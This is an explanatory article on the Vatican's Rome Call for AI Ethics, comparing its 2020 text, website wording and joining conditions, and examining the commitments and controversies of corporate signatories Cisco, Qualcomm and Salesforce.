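# Cisco and later corporate signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics

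## The Rome Call and what it asks of a company, 2020 to 2023

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short statement of principles on how people should design and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body for questions of life and ethics, issued it on 28 February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM signed it that day. Universities, religious leaders, civil-society groups and a small number of other companies have joined since, including the American technology firms Cisco (April 2024), Qualcomm (June 2025) and Salesforce (October 2025).

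The Call has no legal force over its signatories. As the political scientist Patrick Roberts pointed out in RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), the Catholic Church cannot enact regulations in any state except the Vatican. A signatory has only the obligations it agreed to, so the exact wording matters a good deal. That wording is spread over the 2020 text, a later summary on the Call's website, and a list of conditions for organisations that want to join.

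Five people signed on the first day, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories*: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Academy; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the United Nations; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, gave a speech but did not sign. The theologian and Academy member Cory Labrecque recalled in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that Pope Francis was ill and Paglia read out his address. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) reported that IBM and Microsoft were signing "in a show of support".

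Three days earlier, Paglia had told reporters that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but "a document of shared commitments" that the Academy was proposing (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). He added that the Academy was not starting exclusive industrial partnerships or sponsoring anything. Microsoft and IBM therefore signed a common declaration rather than a contract with the Holy See.

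In April 2021, the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit that Pope Francis set up within the Academy, took over the job of spreading the declaration. The Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) describes the Foundation's work as supporting ethical reflection on technology and encouraging collaboration with states, universities and companies. The Foundation's own *Second anniversary of the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2022) also includes fundraising. Neither account lists supervising the companies that sign among the Foundation's tasks.

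### The 2020 text

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and has three areas: ethics, education and rights. Much of it concerns matters that no software company controls. The education area, for instance, covers school curricula, lifelong learning for the elderly and equal access to teaching. The ethics area, which is closer to a company's business, requires that AI not discriminate, that nobody use it to exploit the vulnerable, and that each person be aware when they are dealing with a machine. Under rights, the *Rome Call* favours new regulation, especially for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

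The companies make their undertaking in one sentence of the Rome Call, in which "the sponsors of the call express their desire to work together" to promote "algor-ethics". The term, later spelled "algorethics", means building ethical principles into algorithms from the start of their design. Six principles define it: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

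In that sentence, the sponsors say only that they want to cooperate in spreading an idea. A company could keep to it by sending executives to conferences, whatever its products did. But the principles themselves contain the word "must", and a company that puts its name beneath "AI systems must work securely" can hardly claim that the standard applies only to others. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar and ethicist who later became the Foundation's scientific director, took the wider view at the press conference. He told reporters that by signing, Microsoft and IBM would be backing ethical principles inside their own AI products, the ones they "develop, sell and implement".

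The executives' own statements were closer to the narrow reading. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), a repost of the press release from the day of the signing, Smith calls the document an important step towards a "thoughtful, respectful, and inclusive conversation". Kelly calls it a reminder to choose carefully whom AI will benefit and to invest in people and skills. Neither announced a change to a product or practice.

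### The website's stronger wording

Readers who go to the Call's website, rather than to the 2020 document, find the same six principles in different words. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* presents them as follows, beside the original:

| Principle | 2020 text | Website summary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable, "in principle" | AI systems must be "understandable to all" |
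| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility ("accountability" on the website) | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | Systems must not follow or create biases |
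| Reliability | Systems "must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

The transparency principle changes most between the 2020 text and the website. The words "in principle" in the 2020 text can mean "as a matter of principle", which would make the rule firm, or "in theory", which would make it quite weak. The website drops those words and uses the phrase "understandable to all". A specialist's account of how a model reaches its outputs might satisfy the 2020 wording, but "all" includes the applicants, patients or passengers affected by those outputs. That is a very demanding standard for most AI systems in use today, and perhaps an impossible one.

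Accountability becomes firmer too. The original describes how people should work, while the summary requires an identifiable person or body to answer for the result. Reliability changes from a requirement that systems be able to work reliably to a requirement that they do so. Inclusion becomes weaker. The 2020 wording sets a broad duty to consider everyone's needs, which the summary reduces to a ban on discrimination that the original already contained in its ethics area. Security and privacy hardly change.

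The Foundation was already using the new wording in its second-anniversary release in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the change was not a response to chatbots.

The wording of the commitment changes along with the principles. Below its list of principles, the RenAIssance Foundation writes that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them, a pledge about a company's own conduct that is not in the 2020 document. Higher up on the same page, the Foundation uses a milder wording, that signatories "committed to request" an AI that serves every person and does not have greater profit as its only goal. The 2020 text does not include this condition about profit either.

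Later descriptions of the Call have mostly used the stronger version of the commitment. The Holy See Press Office wrote in April 2024 that signatories "commit to follow what the Rome Call principles dictate", and SpaceDaily, covering a ceremony in Hiroshima that July, listed the website's phrases on discrimination and accountability as what signatories agree to. IBM is vaguer about its own obligation, describing the Call as a document whose signatories "committed to pursue an ethical approach to AI development". A company under pressure would presumably point to the document it signed, which uses the weaker verb.

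### The conditions for joining

An organisation that wants to sign must also meet a set of terms that are more practical than either list of principles. These terms do not apply to individuals, who can support the Call as "endorsers". The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023 distinguishes between the two routes. For example, the table in the Foundation's *Endorsers* includes Jeff Kavanaugh, global head of the Infosys Knowledge Institute, but his entry does not make the Indian technology company Infosys a signatory.

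The terms for organisations are in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us*. As they stood in November 2026, the Foundation was looking for organisations that

- have the size, credibility and impact to speed up AI ethics in strategic sectors such as technology, health or food safety;
- can lead the international debate by advocating the Call's principles;
- have shown over time, through concrete actions, that they want to commit to and invest in AI ethics;
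- have not adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles.

In return for admission, the organisation must make concrete commitments to apply the principles. It must also promote them in its own field, involve partners as potential signatories, report the initiatives it undertakes, and publicise the Call. The Foundation offers formal membership, a place in a network of like-minded organisations, and a mention on its website.

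The requirement to make concrete commitments is the one that could change how a company builds its products. It sets no minimum or deadline and names no one to judge whether a commitment is concrete enough. Signatories have equal status but have made very different commitments. The American hospital group Providence, which signed in early 2024, listed practical steps in its announcement: ethics consultations, ethical guidelines, continuing research and a dedicated subcommittee. Its vice president for ethics wanted to see "a thumbprint of the Rome Call" wherever the group uses AI (Providence, 2024). The Roya Institute, a human rights group that joined in January 2026, committed itself "within its capacity" to take part in global conversations, raise public awareness and work with like-minded partners.

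Reporting is the requirement an outsider might hope to learn from. The Foundation does not specify who should receive the reports, how often they are due or what they should contain, and it does not promise to publish them. A signatory has to report only the "initiatives undertaken", meaning what it has done to support the principles, so it could leave out a product that fell short of them and still submit a complete report.

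The promotion and visibility requirements are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has issued a press release. They also serve the Foundation's own purpose of gathering signatures, and a communications department could meet both without help from engineers.

The conditions provide for no outside audit of the four requirements and no procedure for removing a member. The bar on incompatible policies covers only what an organisation did before joining, and the Foundation gives no equivalent for members' later conduct. The Foundation could delete a company's name from its website, but the conditions include no warning of this and list no grounds for it.

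The RenAIssance Foundation's mission report for 2022 to 2023 describes the signing of the Call as "a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design", so its staff evidently hoped that signatures would lead to changes in engineering. The pages that follow record events. More than 130 representatives of 40 institutions met at the University of Notre Dame in October 2022, where eight universities signed. Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders signed together at the Vatican in January 2023. Deans of Latin American universities signed that September, and the Foundation's study centre produced a paper on AI and migration. Microsoft appears in the report because Smith promoted three videos about the Call on social media and attended the January ceremony. IBM appears because it helped to organise the Notre Dame meeting and sent its research director, Dario Gil, to the same ceremony. The report gives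 no account of what these or any other companies had done to apply the six principles.

The website also links to a mission report for 2024. In early December 2026, the latest news on the RenAIssance Foundation's home page covered events, cooperation agreements and new signatures. Entries in the civil society section of the foundation's list of supporting organisations give a name and a posting date.

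The closest thing to a company report from the early years is a pair of statements that FAO (2021) published for the Call's first anniversary. Smith wrote that the Call would matter even more as the world recovered from the pandemic, and repeated his phrase about a thoughtful and respectful conversation. Gil was more specific, listing a central governance framework at IBM, protocols for assessing risk, staff training and free software tools that help others with AI ethics. These are concrete measures that fit the principles, but Gil did not attribute any of them to the Call, and a company of IBM's size might well have adopted them anyway.

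Some smaller private organisations had also signed by the spring of 2024. Cisco's news article on its own signing listed the healthcare provider Somos, the consumer group Euroconsumers and the machine-learning firm ML cube alongside Providence. ML cube is a spin-off of the Politecnico di Milano, and its product monitors other companies' AI models and recommends when to retrain or retire them, according to the Politecnico di Milano's *ML cube*. The Call's reliability principle comes close to describing this product.

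### A system that nobody can explain

Writing for RAND a month after the signing of the Rome Call, Roberts imagined an algorithm that classifies a traveller as a risk and bars her from boarding a plane. She gets no explanation because the algorithm's decision process is impenetrable. A signatory could build such a system and sell it to an airport authority, and the signatory's own engineers might be unable to tell why it flagged her.

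The people behind the Call knew that opaque AI systems were common. Benanti told the press conference in February 2020 that "the most efficient algorithms are the ones we understand the least". On the day of the signing, Reuters also cautioned in *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM* (2020) that transparency was still an area of research because the decisions of AI systems are often inscrutable.

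Under the 2020 text, the company can argue that its system is explainable "in principle", since every calculation inside it is open to inspection and researchers may one day make sense of them. The passage on rights is harder to answer. It first says only that it will be essential "to consider some form of 'duty of explanation'" and that "we must think about" making the criteria of algorithmic decisions understandable. It then says that these devices "must be able to offer individuals information on the logic behind the ...", which the airport system cannot do. But this requirement is outside the six principles, and the signatories expressly undertake only to work together on promoting those. Under the website's wording, the company has no defence. Its system is plainly not "understandable to all", so it has broken its commitment to "follow and comply".

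A journalist, a court or an employee would be most likely to discover a breach. The traveller knows that an official turned her away, but may never learn that an algorithm was involved, let alone who made it. The airport authority knows the supplier but has no particular reason to have heard of the Rome Call. The Foundation has not set out any product inspections or complaints channel, and the company's own report to it covers the initiatives the company has undertaken.

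If the facts did come out, the Foundation could write to the company, comment publicly or do nothing, since its conditions do not commit it to any particular response. The traveller's own remedy would come from the state. Roberts noted that no-fly lists in the United States are usually open to appeal. The only apparent sanction under the Call is the embarrassment that a firm advertising its trustworthiness could face if she or a newspaper quoted the Call against it.

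### An offer of value, or a cost

Benanti told Cisco's news site in 2024 that the Rome Call "is not about evaluation or compliance". He called it "an offer of value" that people, companies and society at large are free to take up. He thought the best outcome would be for ethical principles to become such an ordinary part of AI development that the Call could disappear without anyone noticing. Paglia similarly described algorethics as "orientation and guidance" rather than "an instrument of containment", in remarks that Omnes reported.

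On the day of the signing, though, Paglia had also said that joining means "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment" in how signatories develop and distribute their products, according to the version of his remarks in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*. Three days earlier, he had described the partners as "willing even to pay the costs that may result".

Paglia and Benanti do not strictly contradict each other, since a voluntary promise can be expensive, but the joining conditions fit Benanti's description much better. Only the requirement to make concrete commitments could create the costs Paglia had in mind, and the company decides how large those costs are. Providence's subcommittee and consultations presumably take up paid staff time, while a signatory that promised to raise awareness would have spent very little. Early on, Labrecque, an AI and Faith contributor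 who was sympathetic to the project, listed among the remaining tasks working out how the principles could influence industry when upholding them "appears to stand in the way of industrial innovation and productivity".

The admission criteria may keep the extra cost low. The Foundation looks for organisations that have already invested in AI ethics, and in 2020 Paglia spoke of partners "confirming their own practices". A company with an ethics board and published principles can sign on the basis of its past spending.

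To explain why a firm should go further than that, Benanti compared the Call to Central Park in New York. The city acquired the land, taking it away from developers, and the park now adds great value to everything around it. By this argument, restraint benefits the companies as well as everyone else. This is a good argument for having the park, but the developers did not give up the land voluntarily. The city had the power to acquire it, and the Foundation has no such power over the companies that sign.

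## Cisco signs, and an addendum on generative AI follows, 2024

Cisco, the Californian maker of networking and security equipment, joined the Rome Call on 24 April 2024. Chuck Robbins, its chair and chief executive, met Pope Francis privately before signing, according to Catholic News Agency's *Cisco CEO meets Pope Francis, signs AI ethics pledge at Vatican* (2024).

Robbins said that AI was bringing "vast opportunities, but also new challenges", and that the Call's principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology needs a foundation of trust. Paglia was pleased that a company with such a large part in deploying AI had joined. He said the Academy would now look at how to combine "the already present corporate commitment" with the principles of the Call. Benanti said ethical AI requires, among other things, unbiased training data, access to computing infrastructure, skills and rules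 for governing development. He called the signature "a step forward" and credited Cisco's "proactive governance and risk mitigation", according to the Holy See Press Office.

All three men described Cisco as already following good practice. Robbins announced no new rule for Cisco's products, and Paglia put off the question of what should change.

### Why the Vatican wanted a network company

Cisco became known for networking equipment and security software, while other companies build the best-known AI models. Paglia valued Cisco's expertise in "infrastructure, security and protection of AI data and systems". Benanti told Cisco's news site that AI is "also a matter of computational power and connection", and that Cisco has a key role in both.

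Large AI models run in data centres whose machines need fast links to one another, and most people reach the models over a network. A company that supplies those links, such as Cisco, has some influence over how safe the data are and who can get access. It has much less influence over how a customer's model reaches a decision, which is what the Call's transparency and impartiality principles address. Those principles apply to Cisco mainly through the AI features in its own products, such as its meeting software and security tools.

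Cisco also had a training programme relevant to the Call's education area. Its Networking Academy, started in 1997, had taught computer skills to more than 20 million people by the time Robbins signed.

### Cisco's six principles and the Call's six

Cisco already had six AI principles, which its news site described as "largely aligned" with those of the Call. Both lists have six principles partly by coincidence, because Cisco counts security and privacy separately and has no principle of inclusion. Cisco's *Principles for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also adds a working practice to each principle, which makes it more specific than the Call in several places.

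| Rome Call | Closest Cisco principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | The Call asks for explainable systems; Cisco aims to tell users "as appropriate" when and how it uses AI |
| Inclusion | Fairness, in part | The Call covers the needs of all human beings; Cisco treats inclusion as a general company purpose |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Cisco requires its teams to document uses of AI and assess their impact, under the oversight of a group of leaders |
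| Impartiality | Fairness | The Call rules out bias altogether; Cisco seeks to find and correct harmful bias in consequential decisions |
| Reliability | Reliability | Cisco adds a review of each system, with extra testing for higher-risk uses |
| Security and privacy | Security; privacy | Cisco builds both into its existing process for developing software |

Under its transparency principle, Cisco aims to tell users what an AI feature is for, what class of model it uses, how it uses data and what safeguards apply. A customer could receive all of this without learning why a security tool had blocked a particular employee. The practice is closer to a different requirement in the 2020 text, that people must be aware when they are interacting with a machine.

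Fairness is mostly about how a system treats the people it deals with, while inclusion, in the 2020 wording, also covers people it never reaches, such as those without an internet connection. Cisco brings the two closer by calling for training data that represent the people affected and for testing across language groups and regions. But its commitment to correct bias covers only systems directly involved in decisions that could have a legal or human rights impact. Meeting software that transcribed some accents badly would probably fall outside that commitment, though it would breach the Call's principles of inclusion and impartiality.

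Cisco had nearly all of its AI ethics policies and processes in place before it signed. Cisco's *In Hiroshima, a call for peaceful, ethical AI* (2024) reports a speech that July in which Dave West, the company's president for Asia Pacific, Japan and Greater China, gave the dates. Cisco introduced privacy impact assessments in 2015, a human rights policy in 2018 (the company elsewhere dates this to 2012), its AI principles in 2022 and an AI impact assessment in 2023. Signing seems to have changed very little for Cisco's engineers, but it committed the company to the broader idea of inclusion, to supporting new regulation of technologies such as facial recognition, and to the Foundation's conditions on reporting and promotion.

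### What Cisco did afterwards

West's speech at a conference on the Call in Hiroshima is the clearest example of Cisco acting in the Call's name. He described the company's AI governance and said Cisco looked forward to working with its "co-signatories". The speech fits the Foundation's requirement that members promote the Call.

Cisco's chief legal officer, Dev Stahlkopf, mentioned the Call in an undated blog post about the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments linked to the European Union's AI Act. Stahlkopf wrote that Robbins had signed the Call, "confirming our commitment" to its principles. Stahlkopf also described the impact assessments and mandatory staff training on safe AI, but did not attribute either to the Call.

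The responsible-AI and human-rights pages of Cisco's *FY25 Purpose Report* (2025) do not mention the Call, although the responsible-AI pages present the company as a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI and the leader of a consortium on AI and jobs. Cisco's *Responsible AI*, the web page on its current approach, names three industry forums in which the company takes part, but not the Call.

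Cisco did work in this period that fits the Call's principles. In its 2025 financial year, it assessed its most serious human rights risks and continued to act on a study of the workers who label and refine data for AI. It also launched AI Defense, a product that detects attacks on AI models. Its collaboration division publishes a transparency note for every AI model in its generally available products. Cisco presents these measures as part of its own AI and human rights programmes, and it had a commercial reason to sell AI Defense in any case.

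As of early December 2026, there was no public record of Cisco reporting to the Foundation, attributing a product rule to the Call, or bringing in another company. Cisco may have reported privately, since the joining conditions do not require publication.

### The lawsuit over surveillance in China

One of the Foundation's criteria is that an organisation has not taken actions incompatible with the principles. When Robbins signed, Cisco had spent almost thirteen years fighting a lawsuit that accused it of such actions.

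The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999. They sued in California in May 2011, alleging that Cisco knowingly designed and helped build the "Golden Shield", an internet surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to track and torture them. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), by David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, quotes a court filing in which the plaintiffs alleged that officers referred to information from the Golden Shield while beating one of them with an electric baton.

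Cisco called the allegations "unfounded and offensive", according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026). It has also maintained that it sells the same equipment in China as elsewhere, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)*.

Company documents cast some doubt on that second defence. In a 2008 presentation that the Associated Press reviewed, Cisco claimed that its products could detect more than 90% of Falun Gong content online. It called such content a "threat" in other presentations, according to the agency's story in WSOC-TV's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026). The documents suggest that Cisco pitched its products for use against the movement, but they do not by themselves show that its executives knew the police would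 torture people.

The courts never settled that question. A judge dismissed the Falun Gong case in 2014 because the alleged conduct had too little connection with the United States. In July 2023, nine months before the ceremony in Rome, a federal appeals court revived most of it. The appeals judges found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco gave "essential technical assistance" to the crackdown, aware that torture and killings were substantially likely. They decided only that the case could proceed, not whether the allegations were true. In a separate suit by three jailed Chinese writers, a judge in Maryland found in 2014 that Cisco was not at fault for abuses that others committed with the network.

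On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the Falun Gong suit in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. By eight votes to one, the Court also held that a 1991 law on torture does not cover people who only aid and abet torture, which disposed of a claim against two Cisco executives. It returned the case to the appeals court for dismissal of the claims against Cisco under the 1789 statute. Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objected that the justices could have had the lower courts examine the evidence. He noted that state and foreign courts may still hear such claims.

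If the allegations are true, Cisco's conduct was plainly incompatible with the Call, whose ethics area rules out algorithmic discrimination on grounds of religion. The Foundation might still have had reasons to admit Cisco. Nobody had proved the allegations, and the alleged conduct long predated the Call. Cisco could also argue that it had supplied network equipment and that the Call is about AI. The criterion has no standard of proof, and the version on the Foundation's website in 2026 may not have applied in that form when Cisco joined.

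The Vatican does not appear to have made any of these arguments or commented on the lawsuit. The Holy See Press Office's announcement of the signing does not mention it, and neither does the Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. Admitting a company that denied unproven claims was defensible. But Paglia had praised Cisco for its infrastructure and security work, the part of its business that the plaintiffs were suing over, and an outsider cannot tell whether anyone at the Academy asked about the lawsuit.

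### Hiroshima, July 2024

Eleven weeks after the signing, Cisco joined Microsoft and IBM at a meeting of world religions in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July. The Academy organised it with Religions for Peace Japan, a Muslim-led forum from Abu Dhabi and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. According to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), more than 150 participants from thirteen nations attended, and sixteen religious leaders signed the Call in the city's Peace Memorial Park. The new signatories included Buddhists, Hindus and Bahá'ís. The organisers also issued a Hiroshima Appeal for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

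The Vatican reasoned that with the new signatures, the Call represented most people on the planet, since 85% of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition. This overstates the Call's support, because the religious leaders signed without consulting their followers, many of whom have presumably never heard of the document.

The three companies had already signed and attended to show support. According to the Vatican's release from the first day, Brad Smith of Microsoft called Hiroshima "a compelling backdrop" for ensuring that technology serves all of humanity, and West spoke in favour of wide participation.

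IBM went further and issued a press release whose headline said it was recommitting to the Call. As evidence that it kept its commitments, IBM (2024) cited its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency, its internal AI Ethics Board and the AI Alliance, a group promoting open-source AI that it had co-founded in December 2023. The 2018 principles predate the Call by two years, so they cannot be a result of it. The Alliance came later, but IBM described its aims only as "in line with" the Call's principles.

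IBM's research division cited one piece of outside evidence, Stanford's recent recognition of the company's Granite language model as one of the most transparent major models. This recognition is directly relevant to the Call's transparency principle, although IBM attributed it to the approach behind its ethics board. IBM's reaffirmation at Hiroshima set no new target or deadline, so the company's obligations under the Call did not change.

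### The Hiroshima Addendum

On the first day, Benanti presented a short text on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The 2020 Call had been written largely to address systems that make decisions about people. The text, in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, applies each of the Call's six principles to generative systems.

The principle of transparency changes the most. Under the Addendum, machine-made content "must be immediately recognizable to each user", however realistic it looks. The 2020 principle was about explanation, while this one is about labelling. A company could meet either requirement without meeting the other, for example by labelling every image its model produces without understanding how the model works.

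The Addendum also changes the accountability principle. It calls for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content, and for a reliable way to trace the history of images, video and audio, because of the misinformation that it says spread during the pandemic and recent elections. Engineers could act on these two principles, but the Addendum does not prescribe a technical method, and labels are easily lost when people copy text or take screenshots.

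The remaining four principles are more general. Inclusion means that generative tools should respect the range of human cultures, traditions and languages. Impartiality means that generated content must avoid perpetuating or amplifying existing biases. Reliability requires "special attention" to the systems' robustness, and the last principle covers users' security and privacy. The Addendum also extends responsibility beyond developers to suppliers and users, and states that they should consider the technology's long-term environmental impact.

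The Addendum probably does not bind Microsoft, IBM or Cisco. It has no signature clause, no deadline for earlier signatories to accept it and no provision on compliance. The Vatican reported that the religious leaders signed the Call, but did not report that anyone signed the Addendum. AsiaNews' *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence* described the Addendum as a new text that would "complement" the Call.

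The Addendum can also be read as an interpretation of promises that the companies had already made, as its section heading "A renewed understanding of principles" suggests. On that reading, a signatory that accepts the ban on bias must apply it to a chatbot as much as to a hiring tool. This reading fits impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy, where the Addendum adds little to the original. It is much weaker for labelling and for tracing the origin of content, since nobody could have inferred either duty from the six principles of 2020. IBM and Cisco did not mention the Addendum in their own accounts of the meeting.

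## Qualcomm and Salesforce sign, 2025

The American chip designer Qualcomm was the next large technology company to sign the Rome Call, eleven months after the Hiroshima meeting. Its president and chief executive, Cristiano Amon, signed at the Academy on 13 June 2025, five weeks after the election of Pope Leo XIV. Salesforce, which sells business software, followed on 27 October. Sabastian Niles, its president and chief legal officer, signed in place of the chief executive, Marc Benioff. Microsoft and IBM had not sent their chief executives in 2020 either.

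### A new president at the Academy

By the time Amon signed, Paglia no longer ran the Academy. He had turned 80, the mandatory retirement age, in April. Wooden reported in *Pope names priest president of the Pontifical Academy for Life* that Paglia had offered to resign at 75, but Pope Francis asked him to stay on. On 27 May, Leo XIV named Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro to succeed him.

Pegoraro, a bioethicist with a medical degree, had been the Academy's chancellor since 2011. The Catholic Herald, in *Pope leo appoints new head at divided Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025), called that post the "de facto second-in-command", so he had worked beside Paglia for the whole history of the Call. Paglia still spoke for the Vatican side at Qualcomm's signing, as "President Emeritus". Paglia had probably arranged the signing before he left office, though the announcement does not describe any talks.

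In July, Pegoraro answered written questions for Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. He said he had been advised to continue the Academy's dialogue with experts. When asked how the Academy would build on the Rome Call, especially in medicine, he pointed to a November conference in Rome on AI and medicine, organised with a federation of Catholic doctors. He did not mention recruiting more companies.

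His biggest worry about AI was what large companies do with people's data. He told Catholic News Service that big industries now draw their wealth from what people themselves share online. He wanted a "grand coalition" to protect data and thought the work under way in the European Union and the United Nations was not enough. Three months later he welcomed Salesforce, whose software stores other businesses' customer records.

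### Qualcomm

Qualcomm designs the Snapdragon chips found in many smartphones, sells a separate line, Dragonwing, to industry, and licenses its patents. Like Cisco, it supplies underlying technology for other companies' AI. Its chips can run some AI models on the phone itself, which helps privacy because the data need not leave the device. Phone makers and app developers mostly decide which models run there and what they are used for.

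Amon said that joining the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). He promised nothing beyond those principles, which were at least sixteen months old, since the factsheet on them dates from February 2024.

Qualcomm's six principles each begin with "We believe", so they are opinions about what good systems are like and leave open whether every Qualcomm product has to meet them. The accountability principle, that a system should identify who is responsible for its outcomes, comes close to the Call. The transparency principle is much weaker because it covers only "appropriate levels of information" for the people who interact with a system. The air traveller in Roberts's example never interacts with the system that flags her, so this principle would not provide her with any information.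 Qualcomm also has a principle on environmental sustainability, which the Call's six principles do not cover but the Hiroshima Addendum does.

Qualcomm (2025) issued the Foundation's announcement as its own press release and sent the same text out again on 26 June. The announcement says that signatories "commit to follow what the Rome Call principles dictate". Qualcomm may not have meant to take on a stronger commitment, but having published those words under its own name, it would find it harder than most signatories to fall back on the milder wording of the 2020 text.

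Qualcomm has published little about the Call since. In November 2026, the press release was the only news item on its responsible-AI page. On the same page, Qualcomm describes its work with international and national standards bodies and with C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from and how it was edited. The C2PA work is very close to what is requested in the Hiroshima Addendum, but Qualcomm presents it as a way to apply its own principles.

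### Salesforce

Salesforce is best known for software that helps businesses keep track of their customers. It now also sells Agentforce, a system for creating AI agents that can answer customers or follow up on sales leads with little human help. The Call's principles apply more directly to this business than to Qualcomm's or most of Cisco's, because Agentforce agents deal with the public.

Niles said that signing meant "deepening Salesforce's commitment to building trusted and ethical AI" and that people and AI agents must work together responsibly and transparently. He cited no existing principles and announced no new measures, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

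He could have cited several of Salesforce's existing AI ethics measures. Eight months earlier he had co-signed the introduction to the company's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which traces its first AI principles to 2018. In 2023 Salesforce added five guidelines for generative AI: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. An ethics office reviews products, with advice from a council that includes outside experts.

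Pegoraro called the signing crucial because it was "not just a matter of stating abstract ethical principles" but involved "translating ethics into practice". This describes Salesforce fairly well. The company decided in 2017 not to develop facial recognition. Its policy on acceptable uses of AI requires customers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI feature, which makes one of the Call's requirements a contract term.

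The claim doesn't accurately describe the signing, because all these measures came before it and neither man named anything that Salesforce would do differently afterwards. Otherwise, Pegoraro said only that companies like Salesforce were "ideally positioned" to develop concrete solutions and could build ethics into AI from the design stage.

Salesforce lists data masking, which hides personal details from a language model, among the safeguards for its agents. But according to a footnote on the same page, masking for language models "is disabled for agents" and is available for certain other features. A customer who read only the main text would wrongly think that the agents mask personal details, a matter covered by the Call's principle of security and privacy.

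In May 2026 Salesforce summarised its second annual report in *Trust in the Era of Agents*. In its 2026 financial year, the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing features before deployment. That year ended in January 2026, so about nine months of it fell before the signing. The summary does not mention the Rome Call.

### What an outsider could check

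Both companies have made some commitments specific enough to test, though neither made them in the Call's name.

| Company | Commitment | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Work on technology that records the origin of media | Look for a C2PA record on images from devices with its chips |
| Salesforce | No development of facial recognition (2017) | Look through its products |
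| Salesforce | Customers must disclose that an agent is an AI | Contact a business that uses Agentforce |
| Salesforce | No individual medical, legal or financial advice from AI to end users without professional approval | Ask such an agent for advice |
| Salesforce | Certification of Agentforce, its AI platform and Slack AI under ISO 42001 | Ask for the certificate and its scope |

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is the only item in the table that already involves an outside examiner, but it covers the company's procedures, and a well-managed system can still treat somebody unfairly. The test for Qualcomm is also rather loose, since Qualcomm would have done the work it describes even if a phone maker left out the feature.

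Salesforce has also reported publicly on its AI work under a different scheme. In April 2025, Salesforce (2025) answered a standard questionnaire under a reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, which is unrelated to the Vatican's meeting in that city. The questions cover topics such as how a company identifies and classifies AI risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers online. The Rome Call also requires reporting but has no questionnaire and no public collection of answers. The Foundation could easily copy the format, and Salesforce would have little reason to object because it has already answered the questions.

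Leo XIV made a similar point on 30 October 2026, when he told a meeting organised by the Academy that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known but that institutions are needed to put them into practice, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

### The offers to US immigration enforcement

Less than two weeks before Niles signed, the New York Times reported that Salesforce had offered its AI services to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarises the leaked documents. In a five-page memo dated 26 August, Salesforce argued that it was well placed to help ICE hire 10,000 new officers and agents "expeditiously", which would nearly triple the agency's workforce.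 A spreadsheet listed possible contracts with ICE. An internal presentation outlined how AI could help the agency analyse tip-line information and strengthen its investigations.

KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* reports that Salesforce did not dispute that the documents were genuine but said it could not comment on them. The company also noted that it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that other technology companies were helping ICE. The Washington Examiner lists Microsoft and IBM among the companies with ICE contracts, so the Call's first two corporate signatories were already doing business with the agency.

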